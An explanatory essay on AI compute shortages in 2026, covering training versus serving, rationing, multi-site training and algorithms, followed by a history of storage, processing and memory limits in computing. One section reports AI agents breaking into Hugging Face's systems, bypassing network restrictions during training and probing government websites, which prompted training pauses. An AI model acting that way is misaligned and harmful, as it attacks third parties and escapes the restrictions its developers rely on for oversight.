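A shortage of computing would probably affect users before it affected the largest training runs. Frontier developers can move chips from serving customers and running experiments to training, and they can outbid smaller companies for new chips. Both methods should stop helping within a few years. After that, the largest runs can grow only about as fast as the world's supply of computing.

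### How a developer divides its computing

OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research had the larger share in 2024, and most of that share went to experiments rather than final training runs.

A developer that gets no new chips can still expand its largest training run by moving chips from other work. Suppose it has 2 million H100-equivalents and uses 1 million for customers, 800,000 for experiments and 200,000 for its largest run. Moving half of the experiment chips to the largest run would triple that run's size. If training runs are growing fivefold a year, that covers about eight months of growth. Moving every chip would cover about 17 months, but would leave none for customers or experiments.

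Moving chips from serving customers to training reduces revenue. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and its revenue was running at over $40 billion a year by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If half of the computing serves customers, moving $1 billion of that half to training would reduce sales by about $1.6 billion on average. The loss would be smaller if OpenAI cut free use first.

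Developers also need revenue to pay for later training. You and Bye describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more computing, which produces better models. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, so turning customers away has become expensive.

### How far can a laboratory's share rise?

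Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. The range is wide partly because the number of chips running is uncertain. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, but operators need time to install them. A delay of one quarter would leave about 16 million running, and two quarters about 12 million. The three companies had fewer than 4 million.

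With Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory included, the median estimates that Epoch AI published in September add up to about 6.1 million for the five largest developers. That is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. DeepMind's share is especially uncertain because Google also rents chips to other companies and uses them for its own products. The rest of the world's chips run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image generators and other kinds of AI.

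The table shows how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic could use up this room if they start with 20% between them and their computing grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025.

| End of year | Share if world supply grows 3 times a year | Share if it grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 32% |
| 2027 | 36% | 51% |
| 2028 | 47% | 82% |
| 2029 | 63% | over 100% |
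| 2030 | 84% | over 100% |

The middle column follows Epoch AI's illustration. The last column uses the more recent growth rate of newly sold capacity. At that rate, the two companies would need every chip in the world before mid-2029. They would have trouble getting more chips well before that, since Google and Meta own about a third of the total and have their own models to train. If the two companies could get at most 60% of the total in practice, they would reach that limit in spring 2028 with slower supply growth, or in late 2029 with faster growth.

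To keep growing fourfold a year after that, they would need the whole industry's spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Meanwhile, TSMC said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, but new factories take years to build.

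Training would slow at that point but not stop. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips, and each generation would be better than the last.

### Is demand outgrowing supply?

In May 2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world could produce if every Nvidia Blackwell chip served Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. They calculated how long the chips would take to do the arithmetic and how long to move the data. Operators can overlap the two, so the slower one determines the speed. This gave 36 billion output tokens a second for short requests, which they reduced to 20 billion after comparing their calculation with 111 real tests.

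| Type of request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Worldwide output per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| Typical coding agent | 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| Long agent session | 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

Actual traffic looks small next to the first row. The research group Exponential View estimated that all providers together handle about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both input and output. With eight input tokens for each output token, about 560 million of those are output tokens, so the Blackwell chips could handle 36 times as much.

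But many of these chips are used for training, and the leading models probably need more computing per token than Kimi. If half of the chips were available and the average model needed four times as much computing, the margin would shrink from 36-fold to 4.5-fold. Epoch AI found that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and token traffic about 10-fold. At those rates, demand would use up the remaining margin in about 17 months. Including the other 60% of the world's chips would add at most ten months.

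Demand for coding agents could exceed supply sooner. Emberson and Sevilla calculated that software engineers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The top figure is up to eight times the capacity for long sessions, but it is a generous estimate. It rests on reports that some Apple engineers are allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and few people spend their whole allowance.

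The capacity estimate for long sessions is probably too low. Emberson and Sevilla treated every request as new, but an agent returns to the same conversation many times. In a benchmark of coding agents by Quilici, Shan, Ibarra and four others at SemiAnalysis (2026), more than 95% of the input was already in the KV cache. At that rate, a chip handling a 128,000-token request would process only about 6,400 new tokens, though it would still have to store and read the whole cache.

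These long sessions matter because agents now account for most of the work of serving models, according to Quilici and colleagues. Jason Li found in November that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing, so users have some good news. If capacity kept growing at that rate, the 4.5-fold margin would last about 23 months instead of 17 before demand, growing tenfold a year, overtook it.

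### Rationing and higher prices in 2026

Companies were already rationing AI in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's API, through which other companies use Claude, was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. It was down for about 23 hours, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% availability that established cloud companies usually achieve. Some business customers switched to other providers.

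Anthropic also made subscribers' allowances run out faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. It expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, according to its notice quoted in Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits*. OpenAI closed its video app Sora, partly to free computing capacity for coding and business products. Its API traffic had grown from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion at the end of March, a rate that would multiply it seven to nine times in a year.

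Chip rents also rose. The Decoder reports that the hourly price of a Blackwell chip went from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. Later in the year, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents had risen since January by 120% for B200 chips, 160% for H200s and 35% for H100s, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and both sets of figures come from the same price tracker, Ornn. Still, rents normally fall as chips age, so an increase is a strong sign of scarcity. The higher prices mostly affect smaller companies, because the largest developers rent under long contracts.

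Extra capacity relieved the rationing quickly. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which gave it over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within a month. It then doubled the five-hour limits in its coding tool and raised the API limit for its smallest customers from 30,000 to 500,000 input tokens a minute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits*. A competitor had built the site for its own AI work, so some of the computing for Anthropic's customers came out of another developer's supply. At the time, SpaceXAI kept most of the larger Colossus 2 for itself and was still expanding it.

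No frontier developer seems to have announced that it cancelled a major training run for lack of chips. This is weak evidence that training escaped the shortage, because outsiders cannot see a company shrink a training run the way customers notice an outage. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that a lack of computing power was forcing the company to decide which projects to shelve.

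### Training also stopped for reasons of safety

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in the summer and autumn of 2026, citing safety and security. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

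OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had bypassed network restrictions during a training run, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. A gap between model releases in these months is therefore poor evidence of a chip or power shortage.

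### Training across several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power in one place can spread a training run across several sites. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes different data. After every step, the sites exchange and average their gradients, the numbers that show how each parameter should change. Every site then makes the same update, so the copies stay identical.

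The exchange takes a lot of bandwidth. A model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes per gradient, produces 2 terabytes (16 terabits) of gradients. If two sites exchange them during a 10-second step, they need a link of 1.6 terabits a second in each direction, but a modern pair of long-distance optical fibres can carry more than ten times as much.

Distance adds little delay at this rate, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre and each step takes 10 seconds. Splitting each layer of the model between the sites would be much slower. A model with 100 layers would need at least 200 exchanges for every group of data, adding at least a second of delay, and each step processes many groups. Developers therefore keep those exchanges inside one site.

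Google has already trained a frontier model, the largest Gemini model, across several data centres working in step, according to its December 2023 technical report. Prime Intellect, a start-up, spread a much smaller training run over longer distances. In 2024 it trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

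Slower links can work if the sites communicate less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let eight groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. This cut communication 500-fold with no loss of quality, though they tested it only on small models. In the example above, the same cut would reduce the required bandwidth from 1.6 terabits to about 3 gigabits a second. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so a larger run may need extra computing to reach the same result.

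Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread across about two dozen sites, averaging about 420 MW each. Several existing sites are larger. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP discussed earlier would need 4 to 5 GW, about as much as four sites like Colossus 2, so a developer could split it across several sites without waiting for a single campus of that size.

Spreading the run across several sites doesn't help with a worldwide chip shortage, because the run would still need about 13 million H100-equivalents, more than half of what Nvidia will make in 2026. If coordination between the sites wasted a tenth of their computing, it would need over 14 million. All the sites also have to run at the pace of the slowest one, and a fault at one can delay the rest.

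### Can better algorithms replace chips?

Developers can also reach the same performance with less computing. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a developer with no new chips could gain the equivalent of 2.8 times as much computing each year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months per halving, which corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times.

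Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) questioned how much of this progress a small developer could use. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tested individual improvements on small models and reviewed other studies. Together, the improvements accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier work. Most of the difference came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If this is right, a chip shortage would also reduce the benefit of better algorithms.

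Progress is faster in inference. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Falling prices also reflect competition and cheaper chips, so they overstate algorithmic progress. In one common technique, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

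A model's design also affects how long it takes to start answering a long input. In September, Epoch AI found that this wait grows with the square of the input's length for GPT-5.6, but almost in direct proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Going from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens would multiply the wait by about 26 for GPT-5.6 and about 5 for the Claude models.

Reducing the computing needed for each answer may not free any chips, because people ask for more answers. If each task takes a third as much computing but customers run five times as many tasks, total computing use rises by two thirds. Epoch AI expects companies in a shortage to reserve the largest models for work that justifies a high price, such as coding, while ordinary users move to smaller ones. Those users' models might still improve, since small models have been quickly catching up with the previous generation of frontier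 models.

Research into better algorithms also needs chips. Epoch AI reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. That rate cannot continue for long, since it would mean a 64-fold increase in six months, but the agents' use adds to the competition for computing inside the company. A developer that cuts experiments to protect its largest training run may have fewer improvements to use in the next one.

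## Why was storage the scarce input in early computing, and what ended the scarcity?

In 1950 the computer at the University of Manchester could store about 174,000 bits, or 22 kilobytes. About 164,000 of them were on a slow magnetic drum and only about 10,000 were in fast electronic tubes, according to Turing (1950), *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Until the mid-1950s storage was close to a hard limit, because engineers could not build a store that was large, fast and reliable at once. Magnetic cores then made such stores possible, which left cost as the main limit, and semiconductor chips lowered the cost from about 1970.

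### How early machines held data

A mercury delay line stored bits as sound. A crystal at one end of a tube of mercury turned electrical pulses into sound waves, and a crystal at the other end turned them back into pulses, which circuits cleaned up and sent round again. Sound takes about a millisecond to cross five feet of mercury, so at one pulse per microsecond (a millionth of a second) a five-foot tube held about a thousand bits. The design for the ACE, a British computer, used five-foot tubes of 1,024 bits each, according to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*. A longer tube could hold more bits, but the computer would have to wait longer for each number to come round.

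The Williams tube, a cathode-ray tube like those in old televisions, avoided that wait. Its electron beam stored bits as spots of charge on the screen and could reach any spot within microseconds. But reading a spot erased it, and the charge leaked away, so the machine had to rewrite the whole pattern every few hundred microseconds. *The memory in every forecast* (2026) reports that a good tube might run only a few minutes between failures, and that IBM's 701 had a memory fault about every fifteen minutes. Doubling the number of tubes would have roughly halved that interval, so buyers could not simply pay for more memory. MIT's Whirlwind computer reportedly used up $32,000 worth of similar tubes a month.

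Magnetic drums held more, but they were slow because the computer had to wait for the spinning drum to bring the right part of a track to the read head. The ERA 1101, listed in Weik's *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* (1955), could add two numbers in 5 microseconds but might wait up to 17,000 microseconds for the drum. The average wait was half a turn, long enough for 1,700 additions.

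Magnetic cores were small rings that each stored one bit as the direction of their magnetisation. *Magnetic-Core Memory* explains how a machine picked one ring out of a grid. The machine sent half the current needed to flip a ring along one horizontal wire and half along one vertical wire, so only the ring where they crossed received enough to flip. To read a bit, the machine set the ring to a known state, and another wire picked up a pulse if the ring flipped. The machine then wrote the old value back.

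Magnetic cores needed no refreshing and kept their data when the power was off. They also scaled well, since 64 wires could select any core in a 32 by 32 grid, and doubling the wires quadrupled the number of cores they could serve. Whirlwind's engineers replaced its storage tubes with such grids in August 1953, according to StorageNewsletter's *History (1953): Whirlwind Computer Debuts Core Memory*.

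The figures below come from Weik's survey. A word is the group of digits a machine handles as a unit, such as 40 bits in the IAS computer at Princeton. The addition times exclude the time spent fetching the numbers to be added.

| Machine | Main store | Words | Access (microseconds) | Addition (microseconds) | System price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIVAC I | Mercury delay lines | 1,000 | up to 400 | 120 | $950,000 |
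| IAS | Williams tubes | 1,024 | 25 | 31 | not for sale |
| ERA 1101 | Drum | 16,384 | 32 to 17,000 | 5 | not given |
| IBM 650 | Drum | 1,000 or 2,000 | 96 to 4,800 | 672 to 768 | from $3,250 a month |
| ERA 1103A | Cores | 4,096 to 12,288 | 8 | 42 | $895,000 |

Weik warned that each description probably contained at least one error, but the differences in access time are too large for small errors to matter. With core memory, the ERA 1103A could fetch a number in a fifth of the time it took to add two numbers. By June 1956, users at most large scientific installations were satisfied with 4,000 to 8,000 words of fast storage, according to Bauer (1956), *Modern Large Scale Computer System Design*. IBM's 704 could have up to 32,768 words.

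### What a bit cost

IBM's first commercial core memory unit, the Model 737, stored 4,096 words of 36 bits and rented for $6,100 a month, according to StorageNewsletter. For another IBM computer, the 702, the purchase price of the central processor and drum was about 50 times their monthly rent, according to a 1961 price list from the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories. At that ratio, the core unit would have cost $305,000, or about $2 a bit. This estimate may be too high, since StorageNewsletter gives the early price of core memory as $1 a bit.

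The 702's drum cost $113,000. Bauer gives its capacity as 60,000 characters. At six bits per character, the drum cost about 30 cents a bit. Semiconductor storage was then far more expensive. Texas Instruments charged $450 in 1960 for a circuit that held one bit, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*.

Core memory became cheaper but was still expensive. *512MByte of Memory* (2004), a note from Newcastle University, records that half a megabyte cost £330,000 in 1967 and weighed 2,720 kilograms. That is about 20 cents a bit at the exchange rates of the time. Assembling core took so much labour that American manufacturers moved the work to Asia.

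In 1970 Intel began selling the 1103, an early DRAM chip that held 1,024 bits, as many as one of Whirlwind's grids. It stored each bit as a small electric charge that leaked away and needed refreshing, as in a Williams tube, but the chip was far more reliable. The Computer History Museum's *1970* and James (2025) both give its price as 1 cent a bit, but James also gives a launch price of $60 a chip, which would be about 6 cents a bit.

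| Year | Memory | Approximate price per bit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | IBM 737 core unit | $2 | StorageNewsletter, converted from rent |
| 1960 | One-bit semiconductor circuit | $450 | Computer History Museum |
| 1961 | IBM 702 drum | 30 cents | Ballistic Research Laboratories and Bauer |
| 1967 | Half a megabyte of core | 20 cents | *512MByte of Memory* |
| 1970 | Intel 1103 chip | 1 to 6 cents | Computer History Museum and James |

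Core memory also fell to about a cent a bit before chips replaced it, so the first chips may not have been much cheaper, but they were faster and had more room to improve. A chip factory makes all the bits on a wafer together, so fitting more bits on each chip lowers the cost per bit. Chips with 4,096 bits followed in 1973 and 16,384 bits in 1976. IBM had already announced its first computer with an all-semiconductor main memory in September 1970, according to the Computer History Museum.

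### Programming for a small store

Programmers could run a program larger than the fast store by splitting it into overlays, sections loaded in turn into the same space. Suppose a program needed 10,000 words on an IBM 701 whose fast store held 4,096. The programmer might keep 1,500 words in the fast store throughout and divide the rest into sections of up to 2,500, which the machine read from its drum when needed.

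At the speeds in Weik's survey, reading one such section took about 3.3 seconds, long enough for about 54,000 additions. The machine could do other work between words, but only if the programmer had planned for it. Overlays therefore allowed larger programs, but they added delays and took up programmers' time.

On the IBM 650, a program's speed depended on where its instructions were stored on the drum. Each instruction gave the address of the next one. Seven or eight words passed the head during an addition, so programmers tried to put the next instruction just far enough round the drum to arrive as the addition finished. If that instruction had already passed, the machine waited almost a full turn. By 1955, users could get a program that rearranged their code automatically. They could also rent another 1,000 words of storage for $500 a month, which added about 15% to the basic rent.

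Writing years with two digits saved space too. Many small businesses used IBM's 1401, which went on sale in 1959 and typically stored data on punched cards, according to *Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*. A card had 80 columns, so writing 65 instead of 1965 in three dates freed six columns, or 7.5% of the card. Programmers kept using two-digit years after storage stopped being scarce because newer programs had to work with older files. In the 1990s organisations spent heavily on correcting programs that would have read the year 2000 as 1900.

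The Atlas computer, which the University of Manchester and the manufacturer Ferranti completed in 1962, made overlays largely unnecessary. It had 16,384 words of core and 98,304 words on drums, but a program could use both as if they were one store. This technique became known as virtual memory.

Atlas divided data into pages of 512 words, and its core memory could hold 32 pages at a time. When a program asked for a word, the hardware compared the word's page number with those of the pages in core. If it found a match, it read the word directly. Otherwise the machine paused the program, copied the page from a drum into core and resumed the program. To make room, it moved out a page it predicted the program would not need soon.

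The method works well only if most requests are for pages already in core. Suppose reading core takes 2 microseconds and fetching a page from the drum takes 8,000. If one request in 10,000 needs the drum, the average is 2.8 microseconds, but if one in 100 does, the average is 82. Most programs used the same few pages repeatedly, so the average usually stayed low. Replacing the drums with core would have cost over $900,000 even at the 1967 price. Virtual memory is now standard, and operators of AI models spread KV caches over fast and slow memory for similar reasons.

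### Turing's estimate of the storage a mind needs

Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

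Turing started from estimates that the human brain stores between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the lower values and believed that people used only a small part of it for higher thinking, and most of the rest to remember what they had seen. He therefore said he would be surprised if the imitation game required more than 10⁹ bits, half of the 2 × 10⁹ he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought a store of 10⁷ bits was already practicable. According to KubeDojo, he had compared the ACE's planned 200,000 bits with the memory of a minnow in an earlier lecture.

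Turing thought computers were probably fast enough already, since some of their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He saw programming as the main problem. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working for fifty years might finish the programming if they threw nothing away. Working every day of the year, they would produce about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits. Because this was so slow, he suggested building a simpler machine, like a child's mind, and teaching it.

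The storage Turing had predicted arrived roughly on time. At the 1954 price of core memory, 10⁹ bits would have cost about $2 billion, but by 2000 an ordinary personal computer had about that much memory. Storage was no longer the obstacle, but no program had yet met his standard for the imitation game.

Later systems that met it used much more storage. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people hold five-minute conversations with a person and a language model at the same time. The participants took Llama 3.1 405B for the human 56% of the time, so they were right 44% of the time. At 16 bits for each of its 405 billion parameters, the model takes up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, 6,500 times Turing's estimate. A smaller model might also pass, so this result does not establish how much storage the game requires.

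Turing was further off about the speed these models need. Llama uses about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token, and the ERA 1101, at 5 microseconds per addition, would take 47 days to do that many. His idea of teaching the machine was closer to what happened, because Meta's engineers trained the model instead of programming its answers by hand. They solved the programming problem largely by using more computation.

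### Was processing scarce too?

Processor time was also expensive throughout these decades, so scarcity did not simply move from storage to computation. In Weik's survey, the UNIVAC's basic rent was $16,200 a month for a 40-hour week, or about $94 an hour, and longer use cost more. The radiation laboratory at Livermore in California ran its UNIVAC in three shifts a day, seven days a week. Wayne University in Detroit offered time on a slower machine at $75 an hour.

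Most users had to queue. They handed in their programs on cards, and operators ran them in batches so that the processor would not sit idle while a person worked. A programmer might get the results hours later and find that a typing error had stopped the program.

Time-sharing, which MIT demonstrated in 1961, let several people use a computer at once from their own terminals. The processor worked on each person's program for a fraction of a second, then moved on to the next. If each person needed one second of processing in every thirty, one machine could serve about thirty people, not counting the time lost in switching between them. People shared processors this way mainly because not everyone could afford their own.

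Storage was the first limit in one sense, because it determined which programs a machine could run at all. A slow processor could finish a long calculation given enough time, but a program too large for the store could not run until somebody divided it up. Before magnetic-core memory, storage also slowed the processor directly, as in the ERA 1101. From the mid-1950s to the 1970s, storage and processing power were both scarce, and buyers had to divide their money between them.

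Storage and processor time could also partly substitute for each other. Overlays and virtual memory used processor time to save storage, while time-sharing used extra storage to keep the processor busy. A time-sharing computer had to hold each user's program in core or copy it in and out between turns. With too many users and too little core, it could spend more time moving pages than running programs. More memory would then have helped its owner more than a faster processor.

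## How did the limit move to processing speed, then to memory access and heat?

For about thirty years after chips replaced magnetic cores, each new generation of processors ran existing programs faster without any changes to the programs. Memory did not keep pace, so processors spent more and more of their time waiting for data. Around 2004, heat stopped clock speeds from rising much further. Most performance growth since then has come from running many processors side by side, which helps only when programmers can divide the work.

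### Moravec's case for raw power

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student at Stanford, estimated in two ways that AI researchers' computers were about a million times too slow.

Moravec based the first estimate on vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points. He estimated that the visual cortex was a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation, such as finding edges. At ten images a second, the visual system would therefore perform 10,000 such operations on whole images every second. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to perform one, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec lowered this to 100,000 because a computer might not need to apply every operation to the whole image.

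Moravec's second estimate covered the whole brain. If its 40 billion neurons can each switch a thousand times a second, the brain handles 4 × 10¹³ bits a second, compared with at most 10⁷ for a PDP-10. He called this a millionfold gap, although these figures give a ratio of four million. He expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper within ten years, so that a million dollars would buy enough linked processors to match a person.

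His adviser, John McCarthy, replied in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"* (1976) that existing ideas might not be enough even with a billion times the power. He also noted that even a slow computer should be able to process a single image. By Moravec's figures, this would take a PDP-10 about 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. But nobody knew which thousand operations to apply, and finding out would have taken many two-day trials. McCarthy accepted that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase.

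Moravec later based his estimate on the retina, whose function scientists understood better. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he calculated:

- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or movement at one point.
- The retina does this for a million points, ten times a second, which takes 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
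- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it would need 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

The last step is the weakest because, according to the same paper, the brain has only a thousand times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would lower the estimate to 10¹². Moravec recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his figure rose from 10¹² in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, more than any of these estimates, but it costs far more than the $1,000 machine he expected in the 2020s.

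Most AI researchers were short of processing power because of its cost. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but Moravec found that a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Laboratories had less money for each machine, so they bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Chess was an exception because computer companies paid for it. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, used special chips that made it as powerful as a 3-million-MIPS computer when playing chess.

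### Moore's observation and Dennard's rule

Computing became cheaper largely because manufacturers kept fitting more components on each chip. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained that adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging but makes a defect more likely, so at any given time there is a number that minimizes the cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had been doubling every year, and Gordon Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He based the trend on five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

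Packing more transistors into the same area could have made chips too hot. Robert Dennard's team at IBM showed how to avoid this in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, which takes energy proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Its power therefore depends on how often it switches:

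power per transistor ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Dennard's rule divides every transistor dimension and the voltage by a factor κ. Smaller transistors switch faster, so the frequency can rise by the same factor.

| Quantity | Change | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage squared | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Frequency | κ | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Area per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
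| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

Each generation of chips typically shrank transistors by a factor of 1.4, so the same area could hold twice as many, running 1.4 times as fast, without giving off more heat. Dennard and colleagues tested this scaling rule by making transistors at two sizes, one five times smaller than the other (κ = 5). Their electrical behaviour matched once the voltages and currents were rescaled. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's trend could not have lasted for decades without this rule.

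Actual chips did get hotter, for reasons that the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes. Until the early 1980s, chips used circuits that drew power even when idle. By the middle of the decade, most designers had moved to CMOS circuits, which draw power almost only while switching. This cut power more than thirtyfold. But the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts until the early 1990s so that new chips would work with existing systems. Designers also raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed by dividing each instruction into shorter steps. As a result, single-processor performance grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years, and power rose with it.

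### The memory wall

John Backus, who had led the development of the programming language Fortran at IBM, called the link between processor and memory the "von Neumann bottleneck" in his Turing Award lecture, published in 1978. In an ordinary computer, both instructions and data pass through this link. Even to add two stored numbers and save the sum, the processor must fetch an instruction and both numbers, then send the sum back to memory. Backus was mainly concerned that this design made programmers think about one word of data at a time, and he proposed a different style of programming.

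By the 1990s the difference in speed had become a problem too. Processors were improving much faster than DRAM, so designers put a cache, a small and fast memory, on the processor chip to hold copies of recently used data. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, asked how long caches could hide the gap. Their formula for the average time to reach a piece of data is:

average time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × DRAM time

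Here p is the hit rate, the share of requests that find their data in the cache. For example, if a cache access takes 1 processor cycle, a DRAM access takes 4 and the hit rate is 99%, the average access time is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03 cycles.

Wulf and McKee assumed that processors would become 80% faster each year and DRAM 7% faster, so a DRAM access would take 1.68 times as many processor cycles each year (1.80 ÷ 1.07). At a 99% cache hit rate, the average memory access would take 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. They placed the wall at an average of 5 cycles because at least one instruction in five uses memory. Once the average passed 5 cycles, a faster processor would not finish the program any sooner.

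The memory wall was less severe than forecast. Processors improved by less than 80% a year, and a DRAM access in the mid-2000s took roughly 250 cycles instead of the 725 that the forecast implied for 2005. The table applies the formula to both cycle counts and to the 54 cycles implied for 2000.

| Hit rate | DRAM takes 54 cycles | DRAM takes 250 cycles | DRAM takes 725 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.3 | 25.9 | 73.4 |
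| 99% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| 99.8% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

A small change in the hit rate matters more as DRAM falls further behind processors. TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* criticises Wulf and McKee mainly for assuming that the hit rate could not improve. They had reasoned that a program must miss the first time it uses a piece of data. But when a cache loads a piece of data, it also copies the data next to it. If the cache loads 16 numbers at a time, a program that reads a long list in order misses only once in every 16 numbers. Processors can also fetch data before a program needs it, though this requires spare memory bandwidth.

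Caches work poorly when a program reads a large amount of data and uses each item only once. Language models do this when they serve a single user, because their parameters are far too large for a cache. The memory wall still limits this kind of work, which is why accelerators need HBM. Wulf and McKee suggested borrowing ideas from older machines such as the IBM 650, whose programmers arranged instructions around a drum to avoid waiting.

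### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Dennard's rule depended on lowering the voltage with every generation, and by 2004 this had become impractical. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. To keep a low-voltage chip fast, designers have to lower the threshold too, but then more current leaks through transistors that are switched off. The leakage rises roughly tenfold for each 0.1 volt cut from the threshold, so a cut of 0.3 volts would multiply it by about a thousand. With hundreds of millions of transistors on a chip, that would waste a great deal of power.

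The leakage depends on temperature and does not improve as transistors shrink. Dennard and colleagues noted this exception in 1974, when it mattered mainly for memory chips. Horowitz (2014) found that supply voltages had stayed at about 0.9 to 1.1 volts for chips running at top speed. A new three-dimensional transistor shape reduced leakage and allowed a further drop of only 0.1 to 0.2 volts.

With the voltage fixed, a chip's power rises in proportion to its clock speed. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz and was rated at 115 watts. The National Research Council gave 130 watts as the limit for air cooling, which such a chip would have reached at about 4.3 GHz. Today's air-cooled accelerators exceed that limit by using much larger heat sinks. Clock speeds had been growing about a hundredfold per decade, but the National Research Council expected them only to double in the decade after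 2004.

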